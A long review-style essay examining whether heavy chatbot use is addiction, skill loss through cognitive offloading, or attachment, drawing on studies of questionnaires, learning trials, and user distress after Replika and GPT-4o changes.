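For chatbots used as companions, a scale about human relationships may be a better starting point than one about gaming. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapted a relationship scale to measure adolescents' dependence on AI. The study didn't measure functional impairment, so it can't show whether the adolescents with strong bonds came to any harm.

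The choice of questionnaire items affects what studies find. When Dagnino and colleagues regrouped results by what researchers had measured, addiction items were associated with depression, social anxiety and low self-esteem, while emotional items were associated with loneliness, an anxious attachment style and a perception of the chatbot as warm. The studies of over-reliance included an experiment in which students who had worked with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding after losing access to it. Combining these results under "AI addiction" would attribute the problems found in each group of studies to the others.

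### Weak signs at the source

Two of the borrowed signs, salience and tolerance, apparently do not work well even for social media, which makes borrowing them more of a concern. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* is based on Spanish pupils, aged about 15 on average, who answered both the Bergen scale and the Social Media Disorder Scale. The research team included Ciudad-Fernández and Billieux, two of the critics of "ChatGPT addiction".

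The team compared two models of the answers. In the first, all items reflected a single problem. In the second, salience and tolerance formed a group separate from withdrawal, relapse, conflict and mood modification. The second model fitted better on both scales, though the comparative fit index rose more on the Bergen scale (from 0.96 to 0.99) than on the other (from 0.92 to 0.93).

The link between these two signs and better wellbeing comes from this second model, which estimated the effect of each group of signs while holding the other constant. Among pupils with similar levels of withdrawal, conflict and the other signs in that group, those more absorbed in social media tended to be less depressed and lonely. This does not show that absorbed pupils are happier overall, because pupils with one group of signs often have the other too.

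The result also depends on only two items per scale and on pupils in two Spanish cities. Some earlier studies likewise found no link between these signs and distress, although one that divided the items differently found that both groups of items had similar links to wellbeing. These findings are enough to make salience and tolerance poor evidence of harm, which is a weakness in any chatbot questionnaire that includes them.

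Evidence from chatbots is mixed. Chen and colleagues' "uncontrollability" group, despite its name, mostly combines salience and tolerance. Among 892 students, lower wellbeing was associated with withdrawal and negative impact, but not clearly with uncontrollability. However, all four groups, including uncontrollability, predicted more depression, anxiety, stress and sleep problems, so absorption in a chatbot may be less benign than absorption in social media.

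In *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, which studied 803 undergraduates, daily users scored higher than the other students on all four parts of a new addiction scale, including functional impairment. Daily use may cause problems, or the items may partly measure how often people use AI.

### Three constructed cases

The three people below are invented. Assume that each pattern has lasted more than a year.

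- **Maya, a programmer,** works with a coding assistant all day. She plans what to ask it on the train, wants to hand it more work every month, and gets irritable when it goes down. She has stopped solving coding puzzles for fun, and tells a sceptical colleague that she wrote some code by hand when she didn't. She stops at six, takes holidays without it, does well at work and sees her friends.
- **Daniel, a warehouse worker,** talks to a companion chatbot for five hours most nights to escape his loneliness. He thinks about it during shifts and feels wretched without it. He has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it each time. He has given up football and lies to his sister about his hours online. He continues despite two warnings for missing work.
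- **Ruth, an office employee,** uses an assistant for an hour a day to write reports that she used to write alone. She never thinks about it at home and has never tried to use it less. When her company's subscription lapses, she panics, finds that she can no longer write a report, and nearly loses her job.

The table scores the questionnaires on the nine DSM-5 signs of internet gaming disorder, with "chatbot" in place of "game". The lower rows cover the ICD-11 features and the two kinds of dependence. *Prevalence, correlates, and comorbidities of internet gaming disorder and problematic game use* applied the usual threshold of five of the nine signs to gamers in a Korean national survey.

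| | Maya | Daniel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerance | Yes | No | No |
| Failed attempts to cut down | No | Yes | No |
| Loss of other interests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continued use despite problems | No | Yes | No |
| Deception | Yes | Yes | No |
| Escape from bad moods | No | Yes | No |
| Relationship, job or opportunity at risk | No | Yes | Yes |
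| **DSM-5 total (five needed)** | **5, flagged** | **8, flagged** | **2, not flagged** |
| Impaired control | No | Yes | No |
| Rising priority over other activities | No | Yes | No |
| Continuation despite harm | No | Yes | No |
| Significant distress or impairment | No | Yes | Yes |
| **All ICD-11 features** | **No** | **Yes** | **No** |
| Instrumental dependence | High | Low | High |
| Relational dependence | Low | High | Low |

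The DSM-5 count wrongly flags Maya. A clinician who looked for impairment or distress would probably not diagnose her, but a questionnaire total doesn't include that check. Without preoccupation and tolerance, she would have three of the remaining seven signs, and all three have ordinary explanations. For example, anyone might be irritable when a tool they need stops working.

Both sets of addiction criteria correctly identify Daniel. His relational dependence alone would not have been enough to identify him, because it could be just as high if he slept well, kept his job and could stop talking to the chatbot whenever he liked.

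A survey based on either set of criteria would count Ruth as having no problem. She may not be addicted, since she has not lost control over how much she uses the assistant, but she has lost a skill and nearly lost her job. A measure of instrumental dependence would pick up her reliance, but also Maya's, and the LLM-D12 might underrate both because it focuses on decisions. To tell Maya and Ruth apart, an employer or researcher would have to see how well each of them works without AI.

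### Reading the prevalence figures

In a survey, two of these three people would qualify as addicted by the DSM-5 count and one by ICD-11. Published estimates of addiction among real chatbot users vary at least as much, from about 5% to 38%.

The highest figure comes from *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, which classed 91 of 241 students as at risk. The paper stresses that more than a third of students show at least mild maladaptive use, but of those 91, 71 had a mild risk, 20 had a moderate risk and none had a severe risk.

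Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 32.7% showed addictive patterns. The evidence included compulsive checking, with an average of 18 AI interactions a day. Eighteen daily visits to a social media feed might well suggest a compulsion, but a student asking a chatbot follow-up questions about one essay could reach that number in a single sitting, depending on how researchers count an interaction.

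Huang and colleagues found AI dependence in 17% of the Chinese adolescents they surveyed, and in 24% a semester later. The rise could be real, and it could also reflect the spread of AI in that period. A change in who answered may have contributed too, since the number of participants fell from 5,057 to 3,843. Both percentages are based on the five adapted smartphone items.

Sun and colleagues' lower estimate of 5 to 10% comes from a different method, latent profile analysis, which groups people who give similar answers. People in the top of the four groups, labelled "high risk", agreed fairly strongly, on average, with all nine questions, including those about failed attempts to cut down and serious problems at school or work. That makes the estimate more credible than one based on a total score that preoccupation alone can inflate. But the method would also separate people who agree strongly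 from those who agree weakly in a sample where nobody was ill, so it can't establish that the top group has a disorder.

Comparisons between countries are riskier still. In Sun and colleagues' second sample, the high-risk group included about 15% of the American participants and 4% of the Chinese. Their tests showed that the questions worked slightly differently in the two countries, so part of the gap may come from how people answer.

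Even a fairly accurate questionnaire can overstate how common a rare problem is. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 students have a chatbot disorder, and a questionnaire correctly identifies 18 of them but also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 students. A survey would then report a prevalence of almost 12% instead of 2%, and about five out of six flagged students would not have the disorder. These numbers are invented because researchers have not yet established the real error rates by comparing chatbot questionnaires with clinical assessments. Until they do, the published percentages show how many people agreed with a set of statements, and a university that used them to plan treatment could badly misjudge how many students need it.

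## Whether heavy use for work and study can be addiction

The criteria for gaming disorder are based on the assumption that gaming competes with work and study. But an accountant who uses a chatbot all day may be doing exactly what her employer asks. Productive use could still be addictive in principle, just as some researchers think people can become addicted to work. However, when someone uses a chatbot for their job, the usual signs of addiction often have another explanation.

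### What the signs of addiction mean at work

Salience is easy to misread when someone uses a chatbot for work. A translator who spends her journey home thinking about how to get better drafts from an LLM is thinking about her job. It would be more worrying if she had finished her translations but couldn't follow a conversation with her children because she wanted to get back to the chatbot.

Rising use isn't necessarily tolerance. If the translator goes from one hour a day with the LLM to six and translates six times as much, the effect has grown with the use. Her hours may also rise because her employer takes on more clients, or because a new model can handle texts the old one couldn't. It would look more like tolerance if she now needed six hours of checking to feel as sure of one translation as she once did after an hour.

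When the chatbot is part of the work, any conflict may well involve colleagues. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant judged ten imagined workplace scenarios, eight with AI help and two without. Imagining using LLMs for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. These were only intentions, and in a real office fewer questions could mean weaker working relationships or just fewer interruptions. Only real damage to the relationships or the work would count as conflict.

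Impaired control is the hardest sign to judge. An employee may try to cut down by writing more of his own reports, then go back to the chatbot because his manager now expects twice as many. Judging his control requires knowing whether he could cut down if the manager lowered the target. A job can also hide a real problem, because a compulsive user has a respectable reason for every session.

### A survey of software engineers

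Software engineers are a good group to study because many of them use LLMs all day. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries, most of them recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. About 29% had one to three years of experience and 24% had more than ten. They answered 18 questions, nearly all on a scale from "never" to "very often".

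| Group of questions | What they asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence (5) | Thinking about using LLMs, planning to use them more, reflecting on past exchanges, relieving uncertainty, relieving restlessness | Most people answered "often" or "very often" |
| Over-reliance (3) | Accepting code in live systems without human review | Most people said no |
| | Turning to LLMs before documentation or colleagues | About half did so often or very often |
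| | Ignoring coworkers or meetings and trusting LLMs to do the work | A clear majority did so frequently |
| Addiction-related behaviour (10) | Spending more time than intended, growing urges, needing longer for the same help, coping with stress, ignoring advice to cut down, failing to reduce use, failing to keep to a plan to rely less, restlessness, irritability, harm to job performance | For most questions, more than half answered "often" or "very often" |

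Taken at face value, these answers suggest that a large share of the profession has trouble controlling its LLM use. But the same people gave a different impression when they described in their own words how a day without LLMs would affect their work. Forty-five expected to work more slowly or with more effort. Nineteen treated LLMs as their preferred source of support, and some of them would put off work until access returned. Thirty-five expected little or no effect, including one who would switch to Google and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Only a few mentioned an emotional reaction, such as finding the day annoying or draining. De Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that the engineers' use is habitual rather than compulsive.

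That conclusion is plausible, but the open answers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The question was about daily tasks, so people had little reason to mention failed attempts to cut down. Someone addicted to gambling could truthfully say that a casino closing would not affect his work.

In the closed answers, people also reported similarly high frequencies for quite different behaviours, and all ten addiction questions were worded in the same direction, so some respondents may have tended to agree whatever the question. Others may have tried to rely less on LLMs and failed because they had a deadline. The team did not set out to estimate how common these behaviours are, and the survey can't be used to do so. Interviews about specific attempts to cut down, including what prompted them and why they failed, would be more informative.

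### Cognitive offloading

People can lose skills even when they are in full control of their chatbot use. Research on this possibility starts from cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to make a task less mentally demanding. Examples include writing a shopping list, typing a sum into a calculator and asking an LLM to plan an essay.

Offloading work to an LLM is often sensible. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, distinguish between offloading a task and offloading the practice that builds a skill. An experienced lawyer who has an LLM draft a routine letter saves time. A trainee who has it draft every letter may never learn to write one, even though the trainee's letters could look identical to the lawyer's.

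Productivity figures can't settle the question. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that large datasets on AI use mostly show skilled people applying what they already know. To find out whether someone has learned anything, researchers have to test them without the AI.

### Tests after the AI is removed

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported one of the largest such trials in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. The trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and involved about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints rather than solutions,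 and some without AI. Grades during practice rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the hint-giving one. Once access ended, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The hints largely prevented this harm.

In a smaller trial supported by the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored lower, although they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The group without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, and the score gap was widest on questions about finding errors. This fits the idea that the assistant had taken away useful practice.

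In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with fraction problems or reading questions. They gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar, removed it without warning, and set everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved fewer of these in all three experiments and skipped significantly more in two. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some may have given up out of annoyance at losing the help. In the first experiment, weak participants could pass the screening by using the AI. When the team fixed this flaw in the second experiment, the effect fell by more than half.

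Other trials found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in up to 35 minutes, with or without AI. Students who could use AI did better on a test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. Most of those who used it asked for explanations. The few who used it only to do the work for them lost their advantage in essay quality within the week.

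Riva and colleagues also describe a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts, but on a later task without AI, mainly the senior lawyers did better. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, gives the size of the seniors' gain.

The table shows the results without AI. Where a result is in standard deviations (SD), 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

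| Participants | Time of the test | Result, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils, maths | After practice | 17% lower grades with the ordinary chatbot |
| 52 programmers, new library | Immediately | About 50% against 67% on the quiz (0.74 SD lower) |
| 305 adults, fractions | Immediately | 57% against 74% correct (0.45 SD lower) |
| 585 adults, fractions, improved design | Immediately | 71% against 77% correct (0.20 SD lower) |
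| 168 adults, reading | Immediately | 76% against 89% correct (0.42 SD lower) |
| 120 undergraduates, a 2025 trial by Barcaui that Fan cites | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |
| 211 undergraduates, technical topics | Immediately | 0.28 SD higher |
| The same undergraduates | One week later | 0.21 SD higher, just short of statistical significance |
| 133 patent lawyers, drafting | On a later task | Seniors 0.45 SD higher, juniors no average gain |

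Other studies found gains or no evidence of harm, so the negative results do not show that AI generally harms learning. Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other studies, though some of these tested specially designed tutors. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence of harm after AI was removed, and modest gains for less educated participants, but it tested participants immediately and on the same task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study that detected neither lost skill nor lasting learning. Riva and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which the agents kept part of their productivity gains when the AI system went down.

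How people use the AI seems to explain much of the difference. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the seven programmers who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. These groups are very small, and better learners may have chosen to ask conceptual questions. Experiments that assign the type of use avoid this self-selection. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments that steered learners away from having AI do the work, and later test scores rose in four of them.

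Most of this research is about people who are still learning. The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from medicine and doesn't involve chatbots. After doctors began using an AI system that spots growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. Nobody has yet shown that years of daily chatbot use weaken skilled workers' abilities.

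### Calculators and satellite navigation

People already depend on other tools that do mental work for them. A driver who can't cross town without satellite navigation lacks some independence, but hardly anyone would call that an addiction. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which let accountants spend less time on calculation and more on tax strategy. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting people may do worse when they lose a cognitive aid, so the effect isn't unique to AI.

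LLMs differ from these tools in how much they can take over. A calculator does the sum, but the user still has to work out which sum to do. An LLM can do both and then explain the answer. A calculator hardly ever makes a mistake, but an LLM can be convincingly wrong, and the user may need the skill they have stopped practising to notice. Better models will make fewer errors but will also be able to take over more of the work.

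The comparison with calculators is more reassuring for adults than for children. Liu and colleagues point out that pupils need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even if fractions look like something a calculator can handle. An adult who already understands fractions loses much less by leaving them to a calculator. The Liu experiments did not compare AI with calculators or navigation, so they do not show how much worse dependence on an LLM is.

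### A disorder, a trade or a skills problem

Over-reliance is not a disorder in itself. A lawyer who trusts an LLM's citations without checking them has misjudged the tool. The lawyer may start checking as soon as a judge catches a false one, whereas an addicted person can know about the harm and still be unable to stop.

Some heavy use is rational even if the user learns less. A programmer who needs a library for one afternoon has little reason to master it. People may also have some idea of how much learning they are giving up, since the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's trial rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs. But the loss is easy to underestimate. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better with AI than they later did alone.

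When a junior employee uses AI to finish work sooner, the employer may benefit while the employee misses the practice. Brookings' commentary *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who built their judgement before AI, and that firms are now hiring fewer juniors. If so, this could leave a profession short of experts later, even if it makes sense for each firm.

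When delegating work to AI does harm, the harm is usually a loss of skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes how, in medical training, individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together erode a skill. The obvious remedy is to resume practising it. Ruth, the hypothetical office employee who could no longer write a report, would need to write some of her reports without AI, and a diagnosis of addiction would add little.

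Liu and colleagues suggest a process that looks more like addiction. Once people are used to AI finishing tasks in seconds, working alone may feel slower and harder than before, so they delegate even more. They haven't tested this explanation. Even if it is right, it also describes people who dislike washing dishes by hand after getting a dishwasher, and we wouldn't call them addicted. The cycle would resemble an addiction only if someone had good reason to break it, tried repeatedly, and could not.

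### Constant and compulsive use

Someone who uses a chatbot constantly for work stops when the work is done. An office manager, for example, may ask about forty emails in a day and close the chatbot when the last one is sent. A compulsive user continues when there is no longer a work reason to. They might ask for a twelfth check of the same email after eleven found nothing, and miss a deadline as a result. This is close to the compulsive question-asking that some Reddit users described, and it can happen with far fewer hours of use.

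One way to distinguish heavy use from addiction would be to arrange a few weeks without AI for people who say they want to cut down, with a lighter workload and their employer's agreement. Heavy users who aren't addicted should manage, even if they work slowly and complain. Someone who kept returning to the chatbot in secret, with no deadline to meet and despite some harm to themselves, would be much more likely to be addicted.

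Breaking a rule against using AI once would not be enough to show addiction. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. These were online workers with a task to finish, so convenience is enough to explain their behaviour. A fair test would therefore have to record why people went back to the chatbot. It should also have them do some work without AI, to distinguish people who can't keep away from a chatbot from those who keep away easily but can no longer do the job, because the two groups need different help.

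## Whether distress at losing a chatbot is withdrawal or grief

A person who stops talking to a companion chatbot may feel sad, anxious or incomplete. Researchers who view heavy use as an addiction call this withdrawal, while those who view it as a relationship see the pain of separation. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 posts that counted feeling "incomplete" as withdrawal. But *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers a study in which "incompleteness" without AI suggested an emotional bond.

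Whether the distress is classed as withdrawal or grief affects who counts as addicted. Griffiths's standard requires withdrawal, so a user whose distress is grief would not meet it, but could still meet the ICD-11 criteria, which do not require withdrawal.

### What withdrawal and attachment predict

Attachment theory originally described the bond between infants and their caregivers. According to the theory, stress activates an innate system that makes people seek out someone reliable. Researchers later extended it to adult partners, pets and celebrities. When people lose someone or something they are attached to, they feel sad and long to have the relationship back.

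Nobody designed either theory for chatbots, but they lead to roughly different expectations.

| | Withdrawal | Separation or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Using the chatbot less, for any reason | Losing the companion, or feeling that it has become someone else |
| Timing | Starts soon after stopping and fades if the person stays away | Starts with the loss, or the news of it, and may return with reminders |
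| Craving | For the activity and the relief it brings | For one particular companion |
| A similar product | Brings relief | Brings little comfort unless it can pass for the old companion |
| Recovery | Comes with continued abstinence | Comes with acceptance or reunion |

Whether a substitute relieves the distress is a better test than timing for telling withdrawal from grief, since both can start immediately and fade within weeks. A smoker who can't buy their usual brand will smoke another, but someone whose dog has died won't feel much better after borrowing a neighbour's.

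### The four functions of an attachment bond

A strong reaction to losing something does not prove attachment in the psychological sense. An attachment figure serves four functions, and De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companion chatbots serve all of them:

- Proximity maintenance: the person wants to stay close to the figure. In one set of interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked.
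- Safe haven: the person turns to the figure for comfort when distressed. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.
- Secure base: the figure makes the person feel safe enough to explore and try new things. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not.
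- Separation distress: the person suffers when the figure is absent or lost. The main evidence comes from users' reactions when companies changed their chatbots.

De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. A bigger weakness is that the findings come from different groups of people, whereas an attachment figure has to serve all four functions for the same person. Someone who talks to Replika in every spare moment may never draw confidence from it. An addiction researcher could also interpret constant contact with an app as salience.

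The review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues used the same four functions and could not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. Dolan reports that the review's 12 studies, ten of them peer-reviewed, covered physical robots and scripted chatbots as well as apps built on LLMs. Findings about a care robot shaped like an animal may have little bearing on a chatbot that remembers last night's conversation. Because the records of the original search had not survived, the team rechecked each study against published records, dropped two sources and added one, but other researchers still can't fully retrace the selection.

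The review and De Freitas disagree partly because they use different standards of evidence. De Freitas looks for each sign of attachment somewhere in the research, while Impram and colleagues wanted studies that establish the bond itself. Theirs is the better standard for calling a user attached, but people can grieve without meeting it, as fans do when a celebrity they never knew dies.

Some researchers also doubt that a chatbot can be an attachment figure, because it has no feelings for the user. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way but still calls it attachment. It cites a study in which nursing home residents became about as attached to a robotic dog as to a living one. None of the four functions of an attachment figure requires it to care about the person, so a one-way bond could still produce real separation distress.

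### Replika's 2023 update

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's maker then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

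In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

Much of this was ordinary anger at a company. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, while posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of the total. The team also read 100 posts that software had classed as sad. Sixty-five clearly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

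Vasiliu describes the grief, anger and distress after this update as similar to withdrawal. Users could still talk to Replika for as long as they liked, which is one difficulty with that reading. But they had lost a rewarding feature, and someone hooked on erotic role-play could go through withdrawal while the rest of the app still worked. The update alone therefore can't show whether the distress was withdrawal or grief.

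### Disappointment, mourning and imagined updates

In one survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their companion as closer and more supportive than a close friend, but not as close as a family member. The sample was unusual, since these users felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands.

A second survey, designed to separate mourning from disappointment, asked 120 users to imagine that their Replika, a pet and five favourite products had each ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app (75 for both). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than any of the products (a favourite brand, for example, scored 47) and less than a pet (75). These figures are predictions, and people often predict their feelings badly. The respondents were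 also enthusiasts whom Replika's chief executive had helped to recruit.

The team then ran two experiments, with 320 and 302 participants, in which users of various companion apps imagined an update.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8 |
| First | No change, with an option to go back to the old version | 16 |
| First | The companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
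| First | The companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| Second | No change | 14 |
| Second | The companion understands language better | 21 |
| Second | The companion can talk to thousands more people and is in love with over 600 others | 40 |

The last row best distinguishes withdrawal from grief. The companion is as available as before and has lost no features, so a withdrawal account predicts little distress. Yet mourning was almost three times as high as when nothing changed. Some of that may be jealousy rather than grief, but jealousy also concerns a relationship rather than a missing reward.

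The first experiment distinguishes withdrawal from grief less well, because a cold companion is also less rewarding. The option to return to the old version reduced mourning but did not eliminate it, perhaps because people no longer trusted the companion to stay the same. When the companion had not changed, the option slightly increased mourning, which suggests that mentioning an old version can make people wonder what they have lost.

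### The larger study of Replika and ChatGPT

De Freitas's team published a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, which combined Reddit posts with seven surveys of 1,452 people in total, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). Boles (2026) reports in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* that the team analysed 54,861 posts from forums about Replika and ChatGPT. For both Replika's 2023 update and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, they compared the 30 days before the event with the 30 days after.

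The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Figures in the 2024 paper imply a smaller rise for Replika, from about 25% to 38%, so the size of the increase depends on the sample and method. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health.

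The language of these posts fits loss better than withdrawal, because people described a change in the companion's identity rather than a shortage of conversation. But calling the companion "someone else" could also be a vivid way of complaining about a worse product. De Freitas notes that the posts are not clinical assessments and that Reddit attracts heavy users, who may have fewer friends offline. He also told the Gazette that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can bring a sense of security. On this view, the risk is that a company can hurt attached users by changing its product.

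### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warm and flattering style. Users protested immediately, and OpenAI decided within 24 hours to bring the model back for paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision, though developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure probably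 understates the model's appeal to people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

The August removal of GPT-4o resembles a test of whether a replacement relieves the distress. GPT-5 was available immediately and could do the same kinds of things, yet many people wanted GPT-4o back. This is not strong evidence against withdrawal, because GPT-5 may have been less rewarding. It was reportedly colder and less flattering, so a person addicted to praise would have objected too. Subscribers soon had GPT-4o again, so the episode also shows little about how they would have recovered without it.

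Researchers who analysed the protests found quite different amounts of attachment:

- *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts. About 27% expressed relational attachment and 13% expressed instrumental dependency, such as reliance on the model for work. These figures include the 6% that expressed both.
- *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) covered only the first 48 hours. It classed 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English posts as framing the loss in terms of attachment.
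- *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% described experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about OpenAI's response and whether people could trust it.

Differences in language, timing and coding rules probably explain much of this spread, and none of the percentages applies to GPT-4o users in general. They do show that people protested for different reasons. One user in the first study called the sudden removal a huge blow to their business. That user had lost a tool they had learned to work with, which neither withdrawal nor grief describes well.

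### Evidence from many disruptions

Two famous cases could be exceptions, so Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or shut down a chatbot that people used for companionship. They could analyse Reddit data for 19 of these occasions, using about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for wider trends.

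After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by about 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11%, though the last estimate was uncertain enough to include no increase. Expressions of stress then declined slightly each day. These changes are modest, and software inferred people's mental states from their wording.

Reactions were worse when a change removed or restricted something that supported the relationship. The rise in the odds of suicidal expression was about 46% larger than after other disruptions, and the rise for loneliness was about 35% larger. The study can't separate loss from withdrawal here. The larger rises seem to favour loss, but the category includes shutdowns and limits on chatting, which would also cause withdrawal.

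The findings on help with the transition have the same problem. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no such help, but the study treated continued access to an old model, copies of past conversations and farewell chats as one category. Continued access would ease either withdrawal or grief. A farewell chat should do little for withdrawal but might help with grief, so future studies should count it separately.

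Do and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction was about to end. The warning helped strongly attached users most. This fits grief better than withdrawal, since a warning lets people say goodbye but doesn't give them more time with the chatbot.

### What people do after losing a companion

What people do after losing a chatbot may reveal more about their distress than the words they use for it. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of the companion app Soulmate. When the app shut down, many of them spoke of a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

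Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, found similar behaviour in a review of 14 studies. Some users saved their chat histories, wrote down the companion's traits and used both to rebuild it elsewhere. Someone who only craved conversation could easily have downloaded another companion app, so the effort of rebuilding suggests that these users wanted that particular character back.

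Other users avoided all chatbots after theirs had failed. The reviewers call this "transferable withdrawal", a confusing term because "withdrawal" here means pulling away from chatbots rather than craving them. If this were addiction, we would expect users to look for a substitute, but someone hurt by a loss may well avoid one.

The evidence is mixed. Some users moved to other platforms, though they may not all have been looking for the same companion. Others described a kind of detox after losing the chatbot, as they gradually regained control of their time. That sounds more like recovery from an addiction than like mourning. The review also notes that reports of withdrawal-like reactions came mostly from what people wrote online rather than from standard clinical measures.

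Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that users describe grief comparable to human loss and get no closure. The lack of closure could plausibly prolong distress, particularly when a company might still reverse its decision, because a user who expects the old companion to return has little reason to start accepting that it is gone.

### Stopping by choice

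Almost all of this evidence comes from cases in which a company removed a model or feature. Withdrawal should also appear when people choose to stop using a chatbot that hasn't changed. In the 318 posts that Neuroscience News describes, some young people who tried to stop went back days or weeks later. These accounts fit withdrawal better than the reactions to GPT-4o or Replika do, because the chatbots hadn't changed. The Reddit users whom Shen and colleagues studied gave similar accounts.

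But attachment can also explain why users return to a chatbot, since people go back to partners they have left. The analysis of the 318 posts was unlikely to distinguish attachment from addiction, because it counted deepening emotional attachment to the chatbots as salience, a sign of addiction, whether or not the user showed withdrawal. De Freitas suggests guilt at abandoning a companion that seems to need the user as another source of discomfort.

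A planned break could show whether the distress comes from withdrawal or attachment. Researchers could ask regular users to give up their companion for two weeks, with a promise that it would be unchanged when they returned. Half of them could talk to an unfamiliar chatbot of similar quality during the break. Withdrawal would be the better explanation if this substitute relieved their distress, and attachment would be the better one if they enjoyed the substitute but still missed their own companion. Participants should feel distress at the separation but not full grief, because they would know the companion was coming back.

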